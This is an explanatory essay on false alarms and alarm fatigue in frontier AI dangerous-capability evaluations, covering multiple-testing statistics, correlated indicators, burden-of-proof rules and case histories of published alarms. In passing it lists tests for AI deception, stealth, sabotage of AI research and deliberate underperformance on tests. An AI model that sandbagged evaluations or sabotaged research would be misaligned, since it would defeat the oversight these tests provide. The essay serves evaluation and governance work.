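# False alarms across many dangerous-capability indicators, and alarm fatigue

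## How safety frameworks turn many tests into alarms

Developers of the most capable AI models test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into well-defended computer systems. An indicator is a test or measurement whose result can trigger an alarm about one such capability. A single model may face a dozen or more indicators, and each added indicator raises the chance of a false alarm, which is an alarm about a capability the model lacks. False alarms waste time and money. They also cause alarm fatigue, in which people who have already met many alarms that needed no action respond more slowly or less often. These people may then discount an alarm about a capability the model does have.

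Developers set the rules for these alarms in documents they publish about their own conduct, generally called frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" meaning the most capable models of the day). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer commits not to release it, or in more serious cases not to continue developing it, until certain protections are in place. Companies began publishing such commitments voluntarily in 2023. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and explain in it how they define and assess their thresholds.

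### From a test score to a safeguard

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one alarm about cyberattacks from start to finish. The capability threshold was a model that helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Because nobody can measure that directly, the company studied ten or more of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, asked experts what each phase had cost the attackers, and estimated how much of that cost AI could remove. It used this work to identify four key skills (reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden) and create 50 challenges to test them, 12 of them hard.

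Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two of the 11, it found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Experts read the transcripts and counted both as solved because they judged that the model could probably have succeeded without the shortcuts. The result put the model over the alert threshold, a score set below the capability threshold to give warning before a model has the capability.

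Google DeepMind then tested Gemini 3 Pro on a newer and harder set of 13 challenges, each a complete attack in several stages. It completed none of them. Cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold. The company kept its cyber safeguards running as a precaution. If the experts had been unable to rule out the capability, the company's rule was to say so and apply safeguards accordingly.

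OpenAI's procedure has the same structure but uses different terms. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), automated tests have "indicative thresholds", and an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, receives the results. The group can find that a model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) or laboratory studies. It then recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. Neither company adds safeguards on the basis of a score alone. A group of people first weighs the evidence, and fatigue could do harm at this stage.

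### Counting the indicators in one assessment

The cyber alarm was one small part of Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro. The assessment covered four risk domains and an exploratory fifth, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

| Domain | Capability thresholds | The company's own tests | Tests by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1 | At least three multiple-choice benchmarks; open-ended questions; expert red-teaming | Red-teaming in chemistry and biology; radiological and nuclear tests; a laboratory trial using an earlier Gemini model |
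| Cyberattack | 1 | 12 hard single-skill challenges; 13 complete attacks | Attack scenarios |
| Harmful manipulation | 1 | Simulated conversations; a persuasion study with 610 people | About 75,000 prompts |
| Machine-learning research | 2 | Five research-engineering tasks | Sabotage of AI research |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | 2 | 11 challenges in situational awareness; four in stealth | Deception and sabotage scenarios |

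That makes seven capability thresholds. If each benchmark, study or suite of challenges counts as one test, there are at least 12 tests by the company and seven by outsiders. The cyber, research and misalignment suites alone contain 45 individual tasks.

The number of indicators depends on what can set off an alarm. The company combines the five research tasks into one score and compares it with one alert threshold, so they count as a single indicator. The misalignment challenges have no explicit criteria for acceptable risk, and a high score on them would start a discussion but has no prescribed response. However, staff tested several versions of the model during development, and each version is another opportunity for a score to cross a threshold. A fair estimate seems to be 12 to 19 indicators for a fully tested version, though another reader of the same results could defend a lower figure.

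These indicators also overlap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes current practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. It lists strong correlation with broader capabilities, such as scientific understanding and general problem-solving, as one quality of tests that compare a new model with older ones. A model with better general capabilities will therefore raise many scores together, which complicates any calculation that treats the indicators as independent.

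Other companies would count differently, because their frameworks watch for different things. Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro under version 3.0 of its framework; Google DeepMind published version 3.1 in April 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, 3.4, has four thresholds:

- help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon
- help with novel ones
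- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings
- automated research in key domains

That framework has no separate threshold for cyberattack. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds for each. OpenAI is also studying five "research categories", including nuclear and radiological weapons and deliberate underperformance on tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on legal requirements, adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so the list may soon change again.

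Anthropic also differs in stating that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. That leaves room for judgement as tests go out of date, but it also means that an outsider cannot count the indicators before testing starts, and so cannot calculate the overall false-alarm risk in advance.

### True alarms, false alarms and misses

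Both an alarm and the absence of one can be right or wrong. In an invented example, developers assess 100 models, and 10 of them have the dangerous capability.

| | Capability present (10 models) | Capability absent (90 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 true alarms | 18 false alarms |
| No alarm | 1 miss | 72 correct all-clears |

Power is the probability that a test detects its target when the target is present. Here it is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Precision is the probability that an alarm is true. Here 9 of the 27 alarms are true, so precision is one in three. A test can do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

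Precision also depends on how common the capability is. If only one model in 100 had it, the same test would produce about 20 false alarms for a little under one true alarm, so roughly one alarm in 23 would be true. Anyone who judged the test by experience would think it useless, even though its power had not changed.

OpenAI aims for evaluations with both "high precision and high recall", where recall is another word for power. For a given test, raising recall usually lowers precision, because lowering the score that triggers an alarm flags more of the harmless models along with more of the dangerous ones. Improving both requires a better test, or a second test applied to the models the first one flags.

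Using the table requires knowing which column a model belongs in, and nobody knows this for certain with AI capabilities. A nurse can look at the patient when a heart monitor sounds, but experts checking a capability alarm have to run more tests, which can also miss a capability. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw the capability out. So "false alarm" in this field nearly always means an alarm that experts later judged false, and some of the models they cleared may turn out to have the capability.

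### Four sources of false alarms

Alarms that experts later judge false have at least four origins, which are worth naming separately because they need very different remedies.

Chance alarms come from random variation in a score. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so its score can move a little even when the model has not changed. For this reason, Google DeepMind shuffled the answer choices in its multiple-choice tests and asked each question repeatedly. Luck can still affect the results of its cyber challenges, where the company gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded. Under that rule, a model with a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt has about a 53% chance of being credited with solving it. The rule is generous for a good reason, since a real attacker can also keep trying.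 When the test subjects are people, as in the persuasion study, the score also depends on who happened to take part.

Proxy alarms come from tests that measure something easier than the real capability. Google DeepMind says its multiple-choice questions on weapons cover knowledge that is necessary, but not sufficient, for causing harm. A model that fails them probably cannot help much with a weapon, but a model that passes may not be able to either. The older cyber challenges have the same limitation, since each tests one bottleneck skill and an attacker has to string many skills together. Tests like these can have high power but poor precision, and their precision falls as models improve, because more models that lack the full capability will pass. Developers know this, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the usual next steps as adding precautionary safeguards or simulating the threat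 more fully.

An early alarm fires because somebody deliberately set the alert threshold low. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds flag that a model may reach the capability threshold before the next risk assessment. Such an alarm is a forecast. If the model lacks the capability today, the alarm is false by the definition used here, but it may still have worked as its designers intended. However, an early alarm gives readers less to act on each time it repeats for a new model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the cyber alert threshold without reaching the capability threshold.

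A precautionary alarm occurs when the evidence is inconclusive and the people responsible, unable to rule a capability out, apply safeguards as though it might be present. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Later evidence may show that the capability was absent or that it was real. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but later analysis convinced the company that it had not. OpenAI made the same kind of decision about the cyber capabilities of a model named Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and less than four weeks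 later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), concluded that the capability was real. Both decisions could have been reasonable when the companies made them, and the first was not an error just because the danger turned out to be absent.

A single alarm can be of more than one of these four kinds. The Gemini 3 Pro cyber alarm was both a proxy alarm, because the challenges tested separate skills, and an early alarm, because the company had set the alert threshold below the level of real concern. Luck may also have contributed to the result of 11 out of 12.

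Statisticians have well-developed methods for running many tests at once. They require stronger evidence from each test to keep the family-wise false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one test gives a false alarm when no danger is present, below a chosen limit. These methods address only chance alarms. Suppose Google DeepMind had repeated its cyber challenges ten thousand times and corrected rigorously for every other test in the assessment. It would then have known almost exactly how good Gemini 3 Pro was at those 12 challenges, but no more than before about whether a model that good can carry out an attack from beginning to end, which is why it needed the 13 harder challenges. A more exact score also wouldn't prevent alarms from a threshold that somebody deliberately set low. More data can reduce the doubt behind precautionary alarms, but a correction for multiple tests can't determine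 how much doubt justifies a safeguard, because that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction.

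## How the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of indicators

Suppose that each indicator gives a false alarm on 5% of the models that lack the capability it tests for, and write α for that rate. On a safe model, meaning one with none of the dangerous capabilities, a single indicator stays silent with probability 1 − α. If the indicators are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the results of the others, the chance that all m of them stay silent is 1 − α multiplied by itself m times, or (1 − α)^m. In every other case at least one of them sounds. The family-wise false-alarm rate is therefore

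1 − (1 − α)^m

The chance of at least one false alarm rises quickly at first. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research*, a critique of standard statistical practice, gives it as 9.75% for two tests, 22.62% for five and 40.13% for ten, at α = 5%. If the 12 to 19 indicators estimated above for Gemini 3 Pro were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance would be between 46% and 62%.

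### An example with 24 indicators

Suppose a developer's framework covers six domains, with four tests in each, and each of the 24 indicators has a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance that a safe model sets off none of them is 0.95^24, or 29%, so 71% of safe models set off at least one false alarm. The average number of false alarms per safe model is 24 × 0.05, or 1.2. About 34% of safe models set off two or more, so a second alarm is weaker confirmation of the first than it might seem.

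If the developer releases four models a year, all of them safe, it runs 96 tests. It should then expect about five false alarms a year, and the chance of having none is under 1%.

The result depends heavily on the 5% false-alarm rate assumed for each indicator. 21% of safe models would set off at least one alarm if the rate were 1%, and 92% would if it were 10%. A developer that sets its alert thresholds low to get early warning has probably accepted a rate above 5% on some tests, even if nobody has written the number down.

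### Indicators that rise and fall together

Real indicators aren't independent, since general ability raises many scores together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of benchmarks for frontier models, found that one underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 language models on ten benchmarks. A dozen benchmarks would produce about the 79.4% share if every pair had a correlation near 0.8, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

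Without an assumption about how the indicators depend on one another, the formula doesn't apply, and the family-wise rate can only be bounded. It is at least the false-alarm rate of a single indicator, and equals that rate when all the indicators give false alarms on exactly the same models. It can't exceed m × α, which it reaches when no two false alarms fall on the same model. For the 24 indicators, m × α is 120%, so the family-wise rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

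Positive correlation narrows the range if the scores are normally distributed (follow the bell curve). Slepian's inequality implies that higher correlations can only reduce the chance that at least one score crosses its threshold, so that chance is at most 71%, the figure for independent scores. The next table shows the chance for the 24-indicator example, assuming normally distributed scores with the same correlation between every pair.

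| Correlation between indicators | Safe models with at least one false alarm | Average number of alarms on those models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5% | 24 |

Safe models average 1.2 false alarms each in every row, because dependence between indicators changes how the alarms are spread across models but not how often each indicator gives one. With strong correlation, most safe models set off no alarms and a few set off half a dozen at once.

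Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, measured a mild version of the effect by simulating four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing every pair makes six comparisons. If these had been independent, at least one would have shown a spurious difference 26% of the time. Over 2,000 repetitions, the figure was 19%. It was lower because a lucky run by one model affects all three comparisons that include it. But 19% is still almost four times the 5% that a reader of any single comparison would assume.

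Clusters of alarms can be much larger than that. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* describes tests on real and simulated data about chemical marks on DNA. The data contained no true effects, and the cut-offs were strict enough to hold the family-wise rate below 5%. More than 95% of the datasets produced no findings, as intended, but in some of the others as many as 20% of all the features tested were flagged. A researcher who saw only one of those datasets would have had thousands of apparent discoveries and no obvious reason to doubt them.

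Clarke and Hall (2009) showed in *Robustness of multiple testing procedures against dependence* that when tests number in the thousands and their cut-offs are correspondingly extreme, certain common kinds of dependence almost stop mattering, and false alarms arrive nearly as if the tests were independent. A safety assessment with two dozen indicators has few tests and moderate cut-offs, so its false alarms still cluster, and a review panel that receives six alarms about one model shouldn't count them as six separate pieces of evidence.

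The strength of the dependence in practice is harder to estimate than the benchmark studies suggest. They measure how scores vary from one model to another, which is the right comparison for proxy alarms but not for chance alarms. Luck on a set of virology questions has little to do with luck on a set of hacking challenges, so chance alarms should be close to independent. A real set of indicators produces both kinds of alarm, so its family-wise rate probably lies between the rows of the table.

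The correlation can also vary widely with the method of calculation, even for the same set of models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, showed this with five fine-tuned versions of one small model. Pooling all the questions from two benchmarks gave a typical correlation of 0.90. Averaging the two benchmark scores first, as leaderboards do, gave 0.46, because the smaller benchmark then contributed most of the random variation. Treating whole subjects, rather than single questions, as the unit of random variation raised it to 0.92. In the table above, about one safe model in three raises an alarm at a correlation of 0.5, compared with about one in seven at 0.9.

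Some indicators may be only weakly correlated. *Safety, or Just Capability? (2026)*, an audit of benchmarks for the safe behaviour of AI agents, found a median correlation between benchmarks of only 0.22, and a standard check found no common factor. Those benchmarks mostly measure how a model behaves, such as whether it goes along with harmful requests, rather than what it can do. A framework that adds tests of deception or sabotage to its tests of skill may therefore add indicators that are closer to independent, which raise the chance of an alarm more than another test of skill would.

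Dependence between the questions within a test has the opposite effect, because it raises α. If twenty questions concern the same laboratory protocol, a model that knows the protocol gets them all right, and the test contains less information than its length suggests. In further simulations by Mandujano Reyes, ignoring such groups made the margin of error too small by an average factor of 1.4 to 2.1. At a factor of 1.4, a cut-off intended to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 12% of the time. With 24 independent indicators of this kind, 95% of safe models would set off at least one.

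### Repeated looks and highest scores

The count of 24 assumes that the developer runs each test once. Developers usually run them many times, on successive versions of the model and with different instructions and tools.

The same problem arises in clinical trials, where researchers are tempted to check the results as they come in and stop when a difference appears. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's calculation that testing the accumulating data ten times, each time at the 5% level, raises the false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Ten independent tests would raise it to 40%. Here too, the rate is lower because the tests are dependent, since each one includes all the data from the earlier ones.

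Successive versions of an AI model resemble one another in a similar way, although nobody should expect McPherson's figures to carry over exactly. If the developer in the example tests three versions with all 24 indicators, and any crossing counts as an alarm, the family-wise rate lies between 71%, if the three versions always give the same results, and 97.5%, if their results are unrelated. (Both figures keep the assumption that the 24 indicators are independent of one another.)

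Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model with different safeguards, shows why developers accept the extra tests. The company generally tests several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and a "helpful-only" version trained without the usual safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss viruses would score badly on a virology test even if it knew the answers, so several of the reported scores on biology tasks come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Dropping these extra tests would reduce false alarms but could hide a real capability.

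How much the extra runs raise the false-alarm rate depends on how the developer uses the results. Anthropic bases its final determination on the capabilities of the version it intends to release and on the trend across earlier versions. This raises the rate less than sounding the alarm whenever any snapshot crosses a threshold. Using the highest score from all the runs is equivalent to that any-snapshot rule, because the highest score crosses the threshold whenever any score does.

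The highest score also tends to overstate the top model's ability, because it is partly due to luck that won't repeat. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this excess at between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points for the top-ranked models on 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. A threshold of 79% would have triggered an alert at the original score but not at the corrected one.

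Those figures come from choosing among different models, but choosing among prompts or tools for one model works the same way. The excess shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Other things being equal, a test with 20 tasks, instead of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, would have an excess five times as large, or about 4.5 points. Many tests of dangerous capability have closer to 20 tasks than 500, since each task can take experts weeks to design.

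Testing 27 variants of a model amounts to considerably fewer than 27 independent tries. According to Yang and Chen, Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public comparison platform before one release, then released the best. Using 27 as a reference number, they calculated that a claim about the best variant needed the same margin of proof as a claim about the best of 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how alike the variants were.

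It seems right to measure the strongest set-up, since attackers keep trying too and an average over set-ups would understate the danger. But the highest score in a search may be too high, because the winning set-up may have won partly by luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the best prompt's score on the questions used in the search from how well the prompt that the search returns will do on new questions. In the paper's experiments, the first could overstate the second. If a developer picks its strongest set-up on one group of tasks and then scores it on another, it can search as hard as an attacker would without counting the luck of the search as capability.

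### When the developer must prove safety

The alarms discussed so far require evidence of danger. A framework can instead require the developer to produce evidence that a capability is absent, and treat anything less as an alarm. Google DeepMind followed a rule of this kind for Gemini 3 Pro's cyber capabilities, under which it would have applied safeguards if experts could not rule the capability out.

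The most important error to control is now false clearance, in which the developer declares a dangerous model safe. The chance of this error doesn't accumulate over six domains as the chance of a false alarm does. Berger showed this for factory goods in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980), a report that became a journal article in 1982. Berger's example was upholstery fabric, which must meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each property, with at most a 5% chance of passing fabric that falls short on that property, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

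Suppose the fabric is too flammable. It can be wrongly accepted only if it passes the fire test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Requiring it to pass other tests too cannot raise that chance. The same reasoning applies whichever property is at fault, so the overall chance of accepting bad fabric is at most 5% however many properties the buyer tests, with no correction for their number. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The proof doesn't assume that the tests are independent, so it holds even when nobody knows how the indicators are related. Wrong acceptance is most likely for a product that only just fails one standard and easily meets all the others. For an AI model, that would be one with slightly too much skill at cyberattack and no other dangerous ability.

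Requiring products to pass every test also rejects some good ones. Suppose a safe model has a 90% chance of passing in each of six independent domains. Its chance of passing all six is 0.9^6, or 53%, so 47% of safe models trigger an alarm. This is the family-wise formula with α = 10% and m = 6.

| | Alarm requires evidence of danger | Clearance requires evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Error that each domain's test limits to 5% | False alarm | False clearance |
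| Result over six independent domains | 26% of safe models set off an alarm | At most 5% of dangerous models get a full clearance |
| Error left without a limit | Misses | False alarms: 47% if safe models pass each test 90% of the time |

If a safe model's results in the six domains rise and fall together, the share of safe models with an alarm can drop from 47% to as little as 10%. If the results are independent, the developer needs better tests, because each domain would have to pass 98.3% of safe models for 90% of them to pass all six.

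Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a developer needs 299 trials without a harmful result to rule out a harm rate of 1% with at most a 5% chance of error. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of that limit, has a 74% chance of passing this test. If the developer requires the same result in six independent domains, a model with a 0.1% rate in each has only a 17% chance of passing all six. A longer test that tolerates a few harmful results would clear more of these models at the same risk of false clearance, but the extra trials would cost money.

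The difference between the two burdens is clearest when a test is weak. With too few trials, an experiment will usually find no significant difference between people who had an AI model's help with a dangerous task and people who didn't. Under the first burden, the model then raises no alarm. Under the second, the alarm stands, because the result doesn't show that the capability is absent. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends equivalence tests, which require the data to show that any effect is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. Many current results would not meet this requirement. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their own tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports had too few trials to support their conclusion that a capability was absent.

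Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive corrections for assessing several capabilities at once. These are compatible with Berger's result because the two address different claims. Berger's result covers the single claim that the model is safe in every domain. A developer may instead clear each domain separately, for example by removing the model's biology safeguards because the biology tests went well, even though the cyber tests did not. It then makes six claims, each with a 5% chance of error. For a model dangerous in all six domains, the chance of at least one false clearance can reach 26% if the tests are independent, and more if they are not.

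Drug regulators distinguish the two situations in the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) warns that a trial with more endpoints (measured outcomes) is more likely to produce a false conclusion about at least one of them unless the analysis adjusts for their number. Hogan Lovells' *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials* notes that no adjustment is necessary when a drug must succeed on every endpoint to count as effective. The FDA adds that this rule may increase the chance of missing a real benefit. In a safety assessment with the burden reversed, the equivalent error is failing to clear a safe model.

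### Rules for combining results

The 71% in the main example also assumes that a single crossing on any indicator triggers an alarm. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) describes a common way of reading test results that has the same effect, in which the highest level of danger implied by any test is treated as a lower bound on how dangerous the model is. This is sound if tests can only understate danger. If chance or a poor test can overstate it, the highest result is no longer a lower bound, and each added test tends to push it higher.

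A developer could require more tests to cross their thresholds before a domain raises an alarm. In the next table, that number varies, while each of the six domains still has four independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. The last two columns give the chance of catching a real capability in one domain when each test has 80% or 50% power.

| Tests that must cross | Safe models with an alarm in any domain | Real capability caught, 80% power | Real capability caught, 50% power |
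|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 71% | 99.8% | 94% |
| Two of four | 8% | 97% | 69% |
| Three of four (a majority) | 0.3% | 82% | 31% |
| All four | 0.004% | 41% | 6% |

With good tests, requiring two indicators to cross their thresholds instead of one seems to reduce false alarms while missing few real capabilities. With weak tests, that rule misses nearly a third of real capabilities, and requiring a majority of indicators to cross misses more than two thirds.

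Requiring a majority of tests to agree reduces false alarms much less when the tests are correlated. In a single domain, four independent tests under the majority rule give a false alarm on about 0.05% of safe models. If their normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.8, the rate is 2.8%, more than fifty times as high. Under the rule that any one crossing raises an alarm, the same correlation lowers the rate from 18.5% to 10.6%. At a correlation of 1, all the rules give 5%, since four tests that always agree amount to one test. Requiring agreement therefore helps most when the tests fail for different reasons, so a mix of written quizzes and laboratory trials would work better than four quizzes.

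The choice of rule can determine whether a real set of test results raises an alarm. Anthropic used three automated tests to assess whether Mythos 5.1 could help with known biological weapons. The first consisted of two long virology tasks, on which the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 against the company's benchmark of 0.80. On the second, a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, far above the expert average of 0.221. For the third, it had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and the lowest level of concern required all ten. An alarm would have been raised under a rule that required any one test or a majority to cross the threshold, but not under a rule that required all three. Anthropic considered these results alongside its other evidence, concluded that the model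 might have the capability, and applied the corresponding safeguards.

That was a judgement, and nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate of a panel's judgement in advance. Such judgements can lead to an alarm or prevent one. On a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of the same model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, and because the targets were simulated people. Experts can also differ widely. Of the chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1, two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it a score of zero.

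As a rough calculation, suppose a good panel correctly dismisses 80% of the false alarms that reach it. The effective false alarm rate for each indicator drops from 5% to 1%, and the share of safe models with at least one surviving alarm drops from 71% to 21%. If the panel also wrongly dismisses 10% of true alarms, an indicator's power drops from 80% to 72%. The 21% assumes that the reviewers judge each alarm independently. A single panel that reads all the results will bring the same assumptions to each, so its mistakes are likely to cluster too. The panel's own workload also stays the same, because it still has to examine an average of 1.2 false alarms per safe model, or nearly five a year in this example.

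## What happened when AI capability alarms fired

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI raised six alarms that an outsider can follow through published documents. In some, a score crossed an alert threshold. In others, the developer admitted that it could not rule a capability out. The developer later confirmed the capability in one case and cleared the models in two. In the other three, the developer never determined whether the model had the capability, because it applied safeguards, kept them in place and moved on to the next model.

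| Alarm | Finding at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biological and chemical weapons (May 2025) | Capability not ruled out | Left standing |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 series, biological and chemical weapons (from 2025) | Treated as over the capability threshold | Left standing |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons (August 2025) | Over the alert threshold; capability not ruled out | Cleared, and threshold redrawn |
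| Gemini 2.5 Pro and three later models, cyberattack (2025–26) | Over the alert threshold | Each model cleared; alert left standing |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyberattack (February 2026) | Capability not ruled out | Left standing |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattack (August 2026) | Might reach the highest threshold | Confirmed |

Between one and four of the six alarms were true, depending on the three that remain unsettled. Counting Google's cyber alert once for each of the four models that set it off changes the range to between one and four of nine. The precision of these alarms could therefore be anywhere from 11% to 67%, which is too wide a range to show whether they should be believed.

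### The weapons alarm that Google DeepMind cleared

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google judged in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, that the model had enough technical knowledge in certain weapons scenarios and stages to be at the alert threshold. The model scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every weapons-related benchmark shown, and its written answers were often more detailed. Google added in-depth expert red-teaming to its usual tests but still could not decide whether the model had reached the capability threshold.

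The company released the model anyway, with additional safeguards, including blocks on dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse, and limits or bans for abusive accounts. Its protection against model theft already met the level the framework required at the capability threshold. The company had therefore taken most of the measures that a confirmed capability would have required, without knowing whether the model had the capability.

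In November, Google DeepMind reported that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the capability threshold. By then it had also changed the threshold. Under the August definition, a model reached the threshold if it significantly helped a poorly resourced actor with scientific protocols, and so substantially increased that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Under version 3 of the framework, published on 22 September, a model reached it if its help to actors with low to medium resources was enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) said the new definitions were generally meant to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance.

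Including better-resourced actors in the weapons threshold makes it easier for a model to reach, because such people can do more with the same advice. Requiring expected harm probably makes it harder to reach. Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is to succeed as well as how bad it would be, so practical obstacles, such as getting hold of restricted materials, now lower the estimate. The company also concedes that its estimates of expected harm are highly uncertain, because there is so little historical data.

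Gemini 3 Pro, the first major model assessed under the new version, did not reach even the alert threshold for these weapons, although it did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research. It made a notable gain over Deep Think on the LAB-Bench questions about cloning DNA. Its score on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories did not change significantly.

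So the alarm stopped even though the scores had held steady or risen. Better measurement may be part of the reason. The company now had early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices doing laboratory work using language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to novices using only the internet. Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro saved trained users time but gave less trained users little help and sometimes hindered them. But the company partly attributes the change to its revised framework, which it calls "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

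Separating the two explanations would require judging both models under both definitions. The new definition probably mattered a good deal, since the August alert was based on technical knowledge, and the November assessment treats knowledge as only one ingredient of harm. That is a reasonable correction to an alarm that relied on a proxy. Google DeepMind also kept its safeguards on for Gemini 3 Pro, so the revision did not visibly loosen them. The timing is still awkward, because the company changed the definition less than eight weeks after announcing the alarm, when the alarm was either unresolved or only just resolved. Outsiders now cannot tell whether Deep Think would have been cleared under the definition used to flag it.

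### A cyber alert that four models set off

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattack in February 2026, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company documents. It was the fourth model to do so, after Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. As with the earlier three, the company concluded that the model remained below the capability threshold.

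The first three alerts did not come true as forecasts, because each following assessment found the capability still absent. But the models improved a lot over that time. In August, Google credited Deep Think with solving 4 of the 12 hard challenges, and the November report listed 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 3 Pro then solved 11, and Google found Gemini 3.1 Pro more capable still.

A reader who checked only whether the threshold had been crossed would have seen no difference between a model that solved about half of the hard challenges and one that solved nearly all of them. Process plant engineers would recognise such an alert as a standing alarm, one that stays on so long that it no longer gives any new information.

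Google DeepMind responded by changing its tests. It dropped older cyber evaluations that provided little information and added the harder set of complete attacks. It kept the safeguards on for all four models. If staff had tired of the repeated alert, one would expect less testing over time. The published documents show more testing after the Deep Think alert, between August and November 2025, though they cannot show how seriously anyone took the results.

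In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covered a much stronger model. The company now assesses models against "tracked capability levels" as well as capability thresholds for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and for loss of control. It found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some components of the research while people remained involved. Gemini 3 Pro had scored well below the alert threshold for AI research a year earlier, so an alarm would have been the first in that domain.

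### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic's first alarm of this kind came with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time tied capability thresholds to numbered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Level 3 (ASL-3) was for models that could help people with relatively modest resources and expertise build weapons. It required filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

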